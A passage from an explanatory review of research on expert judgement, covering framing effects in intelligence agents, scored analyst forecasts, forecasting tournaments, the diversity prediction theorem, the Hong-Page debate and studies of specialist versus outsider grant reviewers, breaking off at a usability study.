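On average, each programme saves 200 people. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the problem in 1981, 72% of people chose the certain option when the wording mentioned lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when it mentioned deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Here "frame" means the wording of a choice, not the expectations a person brings to it.

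*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, put 30 such problems to intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident in their choices. The other adults were generally about as biased as the students and less so than the agents.

*Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that the study compared 36 agents with 63 students and 54 other adults. Special agents made up 77% of the agent group, and another 16% were administrative staff. Special agents are typically investigators, so the study provides little evidence about people who write assessments, though later authors have cited it as a study of "intelligence analysts". The agents may also have differed from the students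 in temperament before they joined the agency.

### Why experience might increase the effect

Reyna's explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people who read the disease problem store both the exact figures and the gist, or simple meaning. The exact figures give them no reason to prefer either programme, since the averages are equal, but the gist does. When the options are described in lives saved, the choice is between saving some people and possibly saving none, so the certain option looks better. When they are described in deaths, the choice is between some people dying and possibly nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. According to the theory, people rely more on gist as they gain experience, which would make experienced people more sensitive to the wording.

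Researchers can test this by leaving out part of the gamble. The theory predicts that omitting the outcome in which nobody is saved or nobody dies will eliminate the framing effect, because it removes the contrast between "some" and "none". Omitting the other outcome should strengthen the effect. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) reports that framing effects appear and disappear as predicted. In the study of agents, a manipulation derived from the theory made the students look as biased as the agents, which suggests that the two groups differed in how they approached the problems and not in some fixed ability.

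Critics have replied that the two wordings may not mean the same thing. For example, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in that version. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who interpret the wordings as equivalent still show the effect. The effect also persists when both options are described equally fully, according to the replication study *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*.

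Skill with numbers does not protect people from framing effects either. Reyna, Roue and colleagues gave a disease problem and a business problem to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Both groups showed framing effects, and the accountants were no better protected on the business problem, which was closer to their work. Students who scored higher on a test of careful thinking showed more framing.

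### Whether inconsistent choices mean worse analysis

A framing problem has no wrong answer. Someone who picks the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other is inconsistent, but her choices lose no lives on average. An analyst, by contrast, has to estimate how likely something is, and her estimate can be accurate or inaccurate. An agent who ignores the equal averages and asks whether anyone might be saved could be very good at working out what matters in a report.

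Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, goes further and argues that relying on gist is associated with healthier and more adaptive outcomes. If so, the agents' inconsistency might be a side effect of a useful skill. But making healthy choices is different from forecasting accurately, so this evidence can't show that experienced analysts judge foreign governments better.

Wording could harm analysis. A report that a third of a regiment has stayed loyal might make a government seem safer than a report that two-thirds has deserted. Reyna points out, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, that laboratory framing effects have predicted behaviour outside the laboratory. To find out whether experience makes analysts more prone to these effects, a researcher could give junior and senior analysts the same report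 in two wordings, ask for probabilities and compare the answers with what happened. The researcher could then measure how much accuracy was lost when the two wordings produced different forecasts.

### Scoring 1,514 forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored real forecasts. They studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for Canada's senior officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, internal drafts of the unit's reports gave numerical probabilities for forecasts. One gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two subject specialists from outside the division judged whether each event had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

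The analysts' forecasts were good, falling on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074, while forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240.

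The analysts' forecasts were also well calibrated, and where they were off, they were too cautious. The simplest correction would have raised their 75% forecasts to 90% and their 90% forecasts to 100%. The analysts were more cautious on difficult questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn caution because they must defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers.

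Experience improved resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. In about 95% of random pairings of an event that happened with one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher forecast to the event that happened. For junior analysts, the figure was about 91%. Senior analysts were no better than juniors at avoiding excessive caution.

This is direct evidence against the idea that experience generally makes analysts worse, but the size of the senior analysts' advantage is uncertain. Only seven analysts counted as senior, and two of them had begun the study as juniors. The significance test treated the 1,514 forecasts as independent, although they came from 15 people, so it probably makes the difference look more certain than it is. "Senior" usually meant more than four years in the unit, but Barnes sometimes adjusted the label for earlier experience.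 When the researchers included question difficulty in their model of the outcomes, experience no longer made a significant difference to how closely forecasts tracked events.

Managers also reviewed every forecast, and analysts often consulted colleagues, so a junior's forecast may contain a senior's knowledge. If so, the real gap between juniors and seniors is larger than the measured one. The study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When Mandel and Barnes included them, the average score rose only to 0.090, so leaving them out does not explain the good results.

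These results are compatible with Heuer's argument, because he expected specialists to do well between turning points. Analysts who do well on 94% of forecasts can still fail on the few that matter most. The unit's region and period included the Arab uprisings of early 2011, which toppled governments in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Mandel and Barnes compared forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and experience, but not by whether they concerned a sudden change. Comparing senior and junior forecasts from the months before the uprisings would be a much fairer test of the mind-set argument than either side's anecdotes.

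### Specialists, dilettantes and forecasting tournaments

Earlier research had been much less flattering. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the probability of political events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or the fall of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. They often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and specialists forecasting in their own field did no better than experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes". Undergraduates did worse than the experts.

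Outsiders therefore matched specialists, while the people closest to being novices did not. Mandel and Barnes note that Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Tetlock chose the questions and asked about events years ahead, whereas the Canadian analysts chose what to forecast and looked only about a year ahead. Some of the events they forecast, such as the absence of a major war, were presumably easy to predict.

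After a National Academy of Sciences report urged US intelligence agencies to track their accuracy, their research agency paid for a forecasting tournament among five university teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed two years of results from the winning team, which Tetlock helped to lead. Its 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events.

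Forecasting skill was real and fairly stable, since the same people kept doing well. Participants who scored higher on tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge were more accurate, as were those who spent longer on questions and revised their forecasts more often. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to probability training or to teams, and both improved accuracy. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for errors such as wishful thinking.

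The link with political knowledge is the one relevant to novices. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date in 2011. Someone who had read only that most members were in favour might expect a quick yes. Someone who knew how the UN works would also know how easily a few powerful members can delay a vote. A novice who doesn't know the institution lacks the expert's frame, but also lacks the expert's reason to doubt that majority support means a quick yes.

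### The disputed prediction market

The tournament did not compare its forecasters with analysts working in the ordinary way. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tried to make that comparison inside the US intelligence agencies. They took 99 forecasts from 41 analysts' reports and posted them on a classified prediction market, where analysts from across the agencies traded on the chance of each event.

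The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market to convert them into probabilities. For each question, a reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The reader then updated that estimate in light of later information, and finally updated the personal forecast. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than those the readers drew from the reports. Stastny and Lehner attributed the market's greater accuracy to the wisdom of crowds.

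Mandel (2019) disagreed, reanalysing the data and publishing the Brier scores for each kind of forecast in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*.

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before seeing the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
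| The same estimates, updated with later information | 0.238 |
| Readers' own updated forecasts | 0.150 |

Before they opened the report, the readers, working alone, had forecast about as accurately as the market. Their final forecasts were slightly better than the market's, though the difference could be due to chance. These figures show no clear benefit from a crowd.

Mandel also doubted that the readers could put their own forecasts aside while estimating what a report implied. Students had the same difficulty in 1989 when they knew the companies' actual earnings. The readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their estimates for the reports. That is weaker evidence than he suggested, because two well-informed forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influences the other. He added that readers who were more accurate themselves also drew more accurate forecasts from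 the reports. But there were only five readers, and they answered different numbers of questions, so some may have had easier ones.

The table cannot settle whether the five outsiders to the subject forecast better than the specialists who wrote the reports, because the specialists never gave numbers. If an analyst privately thought an event 85% probable but called it "likely", a reader who translated that as 65% could have made her look worse than she was. The readers' own forecasts improved from 0.194 to 0.150, so they may have learned something from the reports, though they had also seen newer information by then. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who use ordinary methods, with the analysts stating their own probabilities or using a fixed scale of words. The Canadian unit had shown that analysts can state their own probabilities in their daily work.

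### Experts and superforecasters on the progress of AI

The people who did best in the forecasting tournaments became known as superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scored superforecasters and specialists on the same questions. This tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to make numerical forecasts of risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. On those questions, the two groups were equally accurate overall.

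*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

This reverses Heuer's pattern, because the change was sudden and the generalists' forecasts lagged further behind it. One plausible reason is that superforecasters learn to start from past rates, which mislead when a trend speeds up. People who work in a fast-moving field may expect rapid change, so specialist knowledge does not always bias them towards continuity. However, the three tests are related, so they are close to a single event. One event can't show whether specialists usually see turning points first or last, and that is also true of Germany in 1989.

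### Where experience helps

Daniel Kahneman, who studied biased judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled decisions by people such as fire commanders, agreed in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with timely feedback. Larrick and Feiler give much the same two conditions.

An analyst's routine work partly meets the conditions for learning from experience. Governments pass budgets, armies hold exercises and rival factions fail to unite, year after year, and an analyst soon learns whether a six-month forecast was right. That may be why the senior Canadian analysts were better than the juniors at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They could have learned faster if their forecasts had been scored systematically, which intelligence agencies seldom do. Without scores, an analyst may see that she was right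 but not that she was too cautious, which would explain why seniors and juniors shared that fault.

Revolutions meet neither condition, because they are rare and their causes differ. If a country has a 2% chance of a revolution each year, an analyst who rules one out every year for 20 years has a 67% chance of never being wrong, and every quiet year will seem to confirm her judgement. Davis describes a senior analyst who spoke Farsi and had worked on Iran for more than 20 years, which had been good practice at recognising a stable Iran. In August 1978, that analyst judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. The shah fell five months later.

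By the same reasoning, a newcomer has no special advantage, because she has had no practice with revolutions either. She may raise the alarm more readily, and if she is right, people will remember it. Her managers would have to count her false alarms too to know whether she sees more than the specialist or just worries more.

It also suggests why generalists sometimes match specialists. Tournament participants forecast many different events, receive a score for each and revise their estimates often, so they practise forecasting itself and get feedback on their probabilities that many specialists lack. They also know a good deal about the subject. Mellers and colleagues required at least a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests, and almost two-thirds of the participants had some postgraduate training. Superforecasters are a small group selected from such people for their records, so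 their results show what practised outsiders can do. To learn about novices, a researcher would have to score people with neither the knowledge nor the practice. Tetlock's undergraduates came closest to that description, and they scored worse than the experts.

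## Why a less accurate judge can still improve a panel

The undergraduates in Tetlock's study forecast political events less accurately than the experts did, but averaging in their forecasts might still have improved the experts' own. That depends on how large the undergraduates' errors were and how much the experts shared them.

### The averaging identity

Suppose several people estimate the same number and the panel reports their average. Then this always holds:

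squared error of the average = average squared error of the judges − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own mean. It can't be negative, so by this measure the panel's answer is never worse than its members are on average.

To derive the identity, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) splits each judge's error into the error of the panel's average and the distance between that judge's estimate and the average. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel across the panel because the distances above and below the average are equal in total. Averaging over the judges therefore leaves the squared error of the panel's average plus the variance of the estimates, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

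*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies the identity to groups of AI forecasters, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and says later work extended it to other ways of scoring errors, such as the logarithmic scores common in forecasting. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the identity also holds when some judges count for more than others. Social scientists know it as Scott Page's "diversity prediction theorem". The theorem does not prove that more varied estimates make a panel more accurate, because a wild guess raises the average squared error as well as the variance. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that people sometimes misread it this way.

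### A novice who errs in the other direction

In an invented example, two mathematics teachers estimate what percentage of pupils will solve an equation. The right answer is 50%. Both teachers learned from the same textbooks what pupils find easy, and they say 60% and 58%. A novice who has forgotten all her algebra says 35%.

| | Two teachers | Two teachers and the novice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, in points | +10, +8 | +10, +8, −15 |
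| Average squared error | 82 | 129.7 |
| Variance of the estimates | 1 | 128.7 |
| Squared error of the average | 81 | 1 |
| Error of the average | +9 | +1 |

The novice is less accurate than either teacher, and adding her raises the average squared error by more than half. But it raises the variance of the estimates by even more, so the panel's error falls from 9 points to 1.

If all three count equally, the novice improves the panel whenever her error is between −45 and +9 points, which means a guess above 5% and below 59%. Because the teachers guess too high, a novice who is 40 points too low improves the panel, while one who is 12 points too high makes it worse. A guess of 0% would increase the variance sixfold, to 774, but the panel would be 10.7 points too low, which is worse than the teachers alone.

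Nobody knows in advance which way a novice will err on a particular question. Suppose the teachers' estimates are always 10 and 8 points too high, while the novice's errors average zero. Over many questions, adding her estimates lowers the panel's average squared error as long as the standard deviation of her errors is below about 20 points. If her estimates also average 9 points too high, any scatter in her errors makes the panel worse.

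Averaging can't cancel an error that everyone makes in the same direction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, so an average of their forecasts would have too. The novice must also give her own estimate, because she adds nothing if she talks to the teachers first and defers to them, as the chairman of the warning committee deferred to the CIA's Middle East experts in 1973.

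### When equal weight does harm

The teachers in the example had a constant bias. Many experts don't, and then a novice is less useful. Suppose an expert and a novice are both right on average, but the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the novice's a standard deviation of 2. Their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so they tend slightly to err in the same direction. If the novice's estimate gets weight w and the expert's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

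(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 4 + 2w(1 − w) × 0.2 × 1 × 2

Variance here means how far the combined answer strays from the truth over many questions, not how much the judges disagree on a single question.

| Weight on the novice | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/7 | 0.91 |
| 2/7 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.45 |

Giving the novice equal weight makes the answer 45% worse by this measure. Her best weight is one seventh, and any weight above two sevenths does harm. Even the best weight only reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.96.

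The novice's estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation between her errors and the expert's is below the expert's standard deviation divided by the novice's, which is 0.5 here. At a correlation of 0.5, when the expert is one point too high, the novice is also one point too high on average. Her estimate is then the expert's estimate plus noise, so it cannot improve the panel's. If her standard deviation were three times the expert's, the correlation would have to be below one third.

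Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) called a crowd "wise" if its combined estimate has a smaller expected error than an individual's. They found that a simple average isn't always wise when the individual is chosen for skill rather than at random, but that there is always some rule for weighting the judges, fixed in advance, that makes the crowd wise. The rule may give some judges no weight, so the result doesn't guarantee that every novice has something to add.

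### How panel size changes the answer

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that a panel's performance depends on its members' expertise and on how independent their errors are. A panel of less expert judges whose errors are more independent can therefore outperform a better-informed panel.

Suppose experts' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another, because they frame the problem in the same way. Novices' errors have a standard deviation of 2 but a correlation of only 0.1. No judge is biased, and each panel reports the simple average of its members' estimates.

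| Number of judges | Variance of the error, experts | Variance of the error, novices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Adding experts barely helps, because they make mostly the same errors. With nine or more judges on each panel, the novices are more accurate. These invented figures favour the novices, who might well share a misconception, which would make their errors much more correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average would never fall below 1.2, however many of them joined.

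*Optimal Forecasting Groups* reaches the same conclusion in a general model. The most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, such as a committee of three, but the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate in a large one, such as a survey of a thousand people. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that in large groups, diversity and accuracy trade off linearly, so a group can give up some of one for a proportionate amount of the other.

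### Hong and Page's theorem

Averaging suits questions with numerical answers. A panel may instead have to search for a good solution, such as an engine design, where one member's idea can replace another's. The best-known argument for diversity in this kind of work is in Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The simulated search takes place on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, which allows 1,320 solvers. The solver (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with four steps and eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends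 when no solver can improve on the current point. The score of a solver or group is the average value it reaches from all starting points.

Hong and Page compared groups of the highest-scoring solvers with groups drawn at random.

| Average over 50 trials | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

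The best solvers used similar step sizes, so they got stuck at similar points, much as the Candidate Masters all stopped at the smothered mate.

Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain the result. It has four main assumptions:

- No solver ever ends at a worse solution than the one she started from.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best one, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
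- One solver in the pool is better than all the others.

The theorem concerns groups drawn at random from a pool in which the same solver can appear many times. Under the theorem's conditions, there is some group size and some larger number of candidates for which a randomly drawn group will beat a group of the same size made up of the best candidates. A large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so someone in it can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. With enough candidates, the group of top performers consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, who all get stuck at the same solutions.

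Hong and Page acknowledged that an ideal group would be both able and diverse, and that their model leaves out communication and learning. Page was bolder in his 2007 book *The Difference*, where he called the claim that diversity trumps ability as certain as 1 + 1 = 2.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem can fail when two solutions are equally good, because a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the proof.

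Her charge that the theorem is trivial is stronger. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by rolling the die 50 times almost certainly includes all six. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 solvers are kept, the group is almost certainly 50 copies of the best solver. Naturally, the group with all six does better. The copies in the theorem all do the same thing. In practice, an employer can't hire 50 copies of an applicant, and colleagues with the same skills can divide up the work.

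Thompson also pointed out that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. If the second-highest point on the circle lies more than 20 steps before the highest, no solver can get from one to the other. She reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions in which two solvers' lists differ. Thompson built groups that scored as high as possible on this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

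*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that her mathematical objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though it values her discussion of randomisation. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the dispute depends on how to measure it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues note that Page had already added an assumption in 2007 that deals with ties. In their simulations, nine randomly chosen solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Groups designed to include as many different step sizes as possible did even better.

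That result answers Thompson's argument about randomness, since deliberately chosen varied solvers beat randomly chosen ones. It doesn't make the theorem sound advice on hiring, because the proof still depends on the copies. The simulation is better evidence, since its ten best solvers are all different.

Grim and colleagues found a more serious problem with applying the simulation to experts. Because the values on the circle are random, a solver who does well on one circle does no better than others on the next. The "best" solvers are only lucky, whereas an expert performs reliably across similar problems. So they made neighbouring points more alike by setting random values at intervals and joining them with straight lines. Skill then carried over between problems, and once the intervals averaged more than about four points, groups of the best solvers won narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 at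 an average of six).

Random groups regained their lead when solvers could choose from a wider range of step sizes, and they did better when everyone searched at once and the group adopted the best solution anyone found. Groups that mixed high performers with random solvers did better than either kind alone in many respects. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions it presents as more realistic.

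Two features of the original model matter more to the question of novices than this dispute does. In the run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so no solver resembled a novice. They illustrated the model with an employer choosing among applicants who were all capable.

A weak solver also can't do any harm in the model, because everyone can see which of two solutions is better and the group never accepts a worse one. Chess comes fairly close to this, since a Grand Master can quickly check a weaker player's suggestion, but medicine often doesn't, because checking a novice's suggested diagnosis may take a scan. The model supports asking novices for ideas that experts can easily test, but it gives no reason to trust novices' judgement about which ideas are good.

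### What to measure before adding novices

To tell whether novices would improve a panel's average, an organiser needs to know how large the novices' errors are and how far the experts share them. The size of the errors includes any constant bias and the scatter around it. Knowing only that novices are less accurate, or only that they think differently, is not enough.

Measuring both quantities requires questions with known answers, which experts and novices answer separately before any discussion. Twenty questions would be too few. If they gave a correlation of 0.2, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.59, and the novice in the earlier example is useless if it is above 0.5. With 200 questions, the range would narrow to between about 0.06 and 0.33.

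The organiser can also test each member's value by leaving them out. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* ranks AI models by how much worse the best available team becomes without each one. An organiser could do the same with a human panel's past estimates, but should choose members using one set of questions and test them on another, or the method may reward people who were lucky.

A judge's background is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* reports, from simulations and surveys on small groups, that social diversity helps only if social identity has at least a moderate effect on people's judgements. Similarly, a novice's lack of training helps the average only if it changes her estimates enough to offset the experts' errors.

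Sometimes a panel can use its records to correct the experts' bias without a novice. If the two teachers in the example are always about 9 points too high, the school can subtract 9 from their average. That removes the bias without adding anyone else's scatter. A novice is more useful when the experts share an error nobody has measured, but then nobody can be sure she errs in the other direction.

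## Non-specialists as evaluators and problem-solvers: field experiments, contests and records

A less accurate judge can improve a panel if her errors differ enough from the experts', or if the experts can easily check her ideas. Grant programmes, design contests and companies have asked outsiders to judge a field's work or solve its problems, and researchers have used several of these schemes to find out what they add.

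### A grant review with random assignment

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as evaluators, about a third of whom had published on such diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. The 12 proposals with the highest scores each won $2,500.

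Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. To measure more finely how far each proposal was from an evaluator's field, Boudreau and colleagues used the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. They compared each proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers and ranked the pairings from closest to most distant. Scores rose steadily with distance. After adjustment for differences between proposals and between evaluators, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 0.86 points higher than the closest ones, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.5. Evaluators received proposals at random, so the specialists' lower scores were not due to worse proposals.

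### Bias or better fault-finding

A specialist might be harsh for selfish reasons, such as fear of a rival project, but Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Specialists protecting their territory should have been especially hard on the proposals nearest their own work. Instead, scores changed smoothly with distance from the evaluator's own work, and senior evaluators behaved much like junior ones. Distant evaluators' scores also varied no more widely than those of closer evaluators, which suggests that they were not guessing.

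Boudreau and colleagues concluded that specialists notice more problems. A medical researcher from another field may see a proposal's merits but miss its flaws. For example, a heart surgeon might see that a new diabetes drug would be valuable, but perhaps only a diabetes specialist would know that the drug breaks down before it reaches the right cells.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because nobody knew how good the proposals really were. As an indirect test, Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by the score each received from its closest evaluator and compared this with the ranking by everyone's average. A proposal's position differed by 32 places on average. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places, so the gap is large, but any single judge's ranking would differ a good deal from a group's. When the researchers removed some of the noise from the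 specialists' scores, their ranking of the better proposals moved further from the group's. That could mean that specialists see fine distinctions, or that they share tastes other scientists lack.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 5,769 proposals that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of medical research, received between 2012 and 2018, and followed the funded projects until the end of 2023. They measured how closely the text of each proposal resembled the reviewer's own publications and counted the quarter of proposal-reviewer pairs with the closest match as expert reviews.

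Only the experts' scores predicted how funded projects turned out. Projects that an expert scored one step worse on a five-step scale later had 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in the most prestigious journals had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores did not predict results any better.

The experts' calibration was worse than their resolution. They were usually right when they disliked a proposal but made large errors when they praised one. They also gave slightly better scores than other reviewers did, whereas experts at the medical school gave worse ones. The procedures may explain this difference, because Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names, while the foundation's reviewers normally considered the applicant's qualifications. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own field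 or deliberately promote it. Similarly, Li's study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health found that applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win funding.

Specialists' criticism predicted poor results in Denmark, so the harsh scores at the medical school probably reflected real faults, at least in part. But the Danish foundation chose reviewers for their competence, not at random, so specialists may have received topics whose results were easier to predict. Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific value, and Franzoni and colleagues could observe results only for funded projects, though they adjusted for this.

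Whichever explanation is right, differences in how harshly evaluators score can make decisions unfair. If one proposal goes to three specialists and an equally good one goes to three scientists from other fields, the second will probably score higher. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for the distance between each evaluator's expertise and the proposal, which would let a funder reduce this unfairness and still use the specialists' knowledge.

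### Very novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues also tested whether evaluators dislike unfamiliar ideas. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million published medical papers. The most novel fifth of proposals received markedly lower scores. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Overall, they estimated that scores fell by 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel.

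This estimate is much less reliable than the one for distance, because researchers can't assign novelty at random. It comes from 72 proposals by the school's own scientists, for which there was enough information to adjust for topic, length, format and the author's record. Without adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. The penalty grew as Boudreau and colleagues added controls, which they argue means other differences between proposals probably did not create it. But as with the red-card data, the result depends heavily on the choice of controls. Very novel proposals may also be less promising on average, in which case low scores would be correct.

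Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators from other fields were more generous in general, but found no significant sign that they particularly favored novel proposals. Such a preference would be expected if specialists' frames made them reject new ideas, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

Another study found that expertise helps. *Do you see what I see?*, a paper by four researchers at Rotterdam School of Management and Aarhus University, aimed to separate the effect of expertise from that of responsibility for deciding. It reports an experiment and 11 months of data from an international firm's platform for ideas from employees and others. Expertise made people better at recognising novel ideas and more likely to select them, while being the decision-maker had the opposite effect (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). This is compatible with the medical school's result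 if responsibility makes experts cautious, since the evaluators there were helping to decide who won prizes. In that case, a funder could ask experts for advice and leave the final choice to someone else, instead of looking for less expert reviewers.

### Narrow and broad expertise at NASA

Some problems need knowledge from more than one field, so a specialist in one field is partly an outsider. Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023) studied such a case with NASA in *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*. In 2018, the agency ran contests on Freelancer.com, an online freelance marketplace, to design an arm for Astrobee, a free-flying robot that does routine jobs for astronauts. In 2021, the researchers recruited people through the same site to evaluate 101 of the designs. Each evaluator rated ten randomly assigned designs for feasibility, novelty and overall quality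 on a scale of 1 to 7.

Lane and colleagues tested the evaluators' knowledge of robotics and asked about their work experience. Evaluators with expertise in either robotics or aerospace rated designs about 0.4 points less feasible than evaluators with expertise in neither field. The specialists at the medical school were similarly harsh. The evaluators with expertise also gave feasibility about 28% more weight, and novelty 23% to 31% less, than the others when judging a design's overall quality.

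Evaluators with expertise in both fields did not rate feasibility any higher, but they gave it less extra weight when judging quality. They commented more often on how the whole arm would work, while robotics specialists commented more on its parts. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who understand both fields can see when an unfamiliar part would improve the whole system. The evidence is thin, because only 13% of the evaluators, or about 49 people, had worked in aerospace, and fewer still also had expertise in robotics.

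The final version of the study, *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), covers 354 evaluators and groups them somewhat differently. Evaluators whose expertise spanned several of the relevant fields rated the designs as more novel than specialists did, but about equally feasible. Evaluators from adjacent fields gave higher ratings for both novelty and feasibility. The paper recommends that organisations use specialists to screen designs for feasibility, then ask people with broad expertise to look for promising combinations.

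That advice is sensible, but the ratings alone aren't enough to show that it works. Lane and colleagues had no measure of how well each design would have performed in space. Evaluators from adjacent fields may have given higher ratings because they were open-minded or because they missed flaws. To find out which, NASA would have to build and test some of the designs the groups disagreed about.

None of these groups consisted of novices either. The average evaluator answered 10.4 of 17 technical questions about robotics correctly, compared with 3.4 expected from guessing, and 87% of evaluators had worked in a technical organisation.

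### Novices who inspect interfaces and fund plays

A more direct test of novices comes from software design. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (1992), Jakob Nielsen asked three groups to use a short list of general design principles to look for features of a telephone banking system that would confuse customers.

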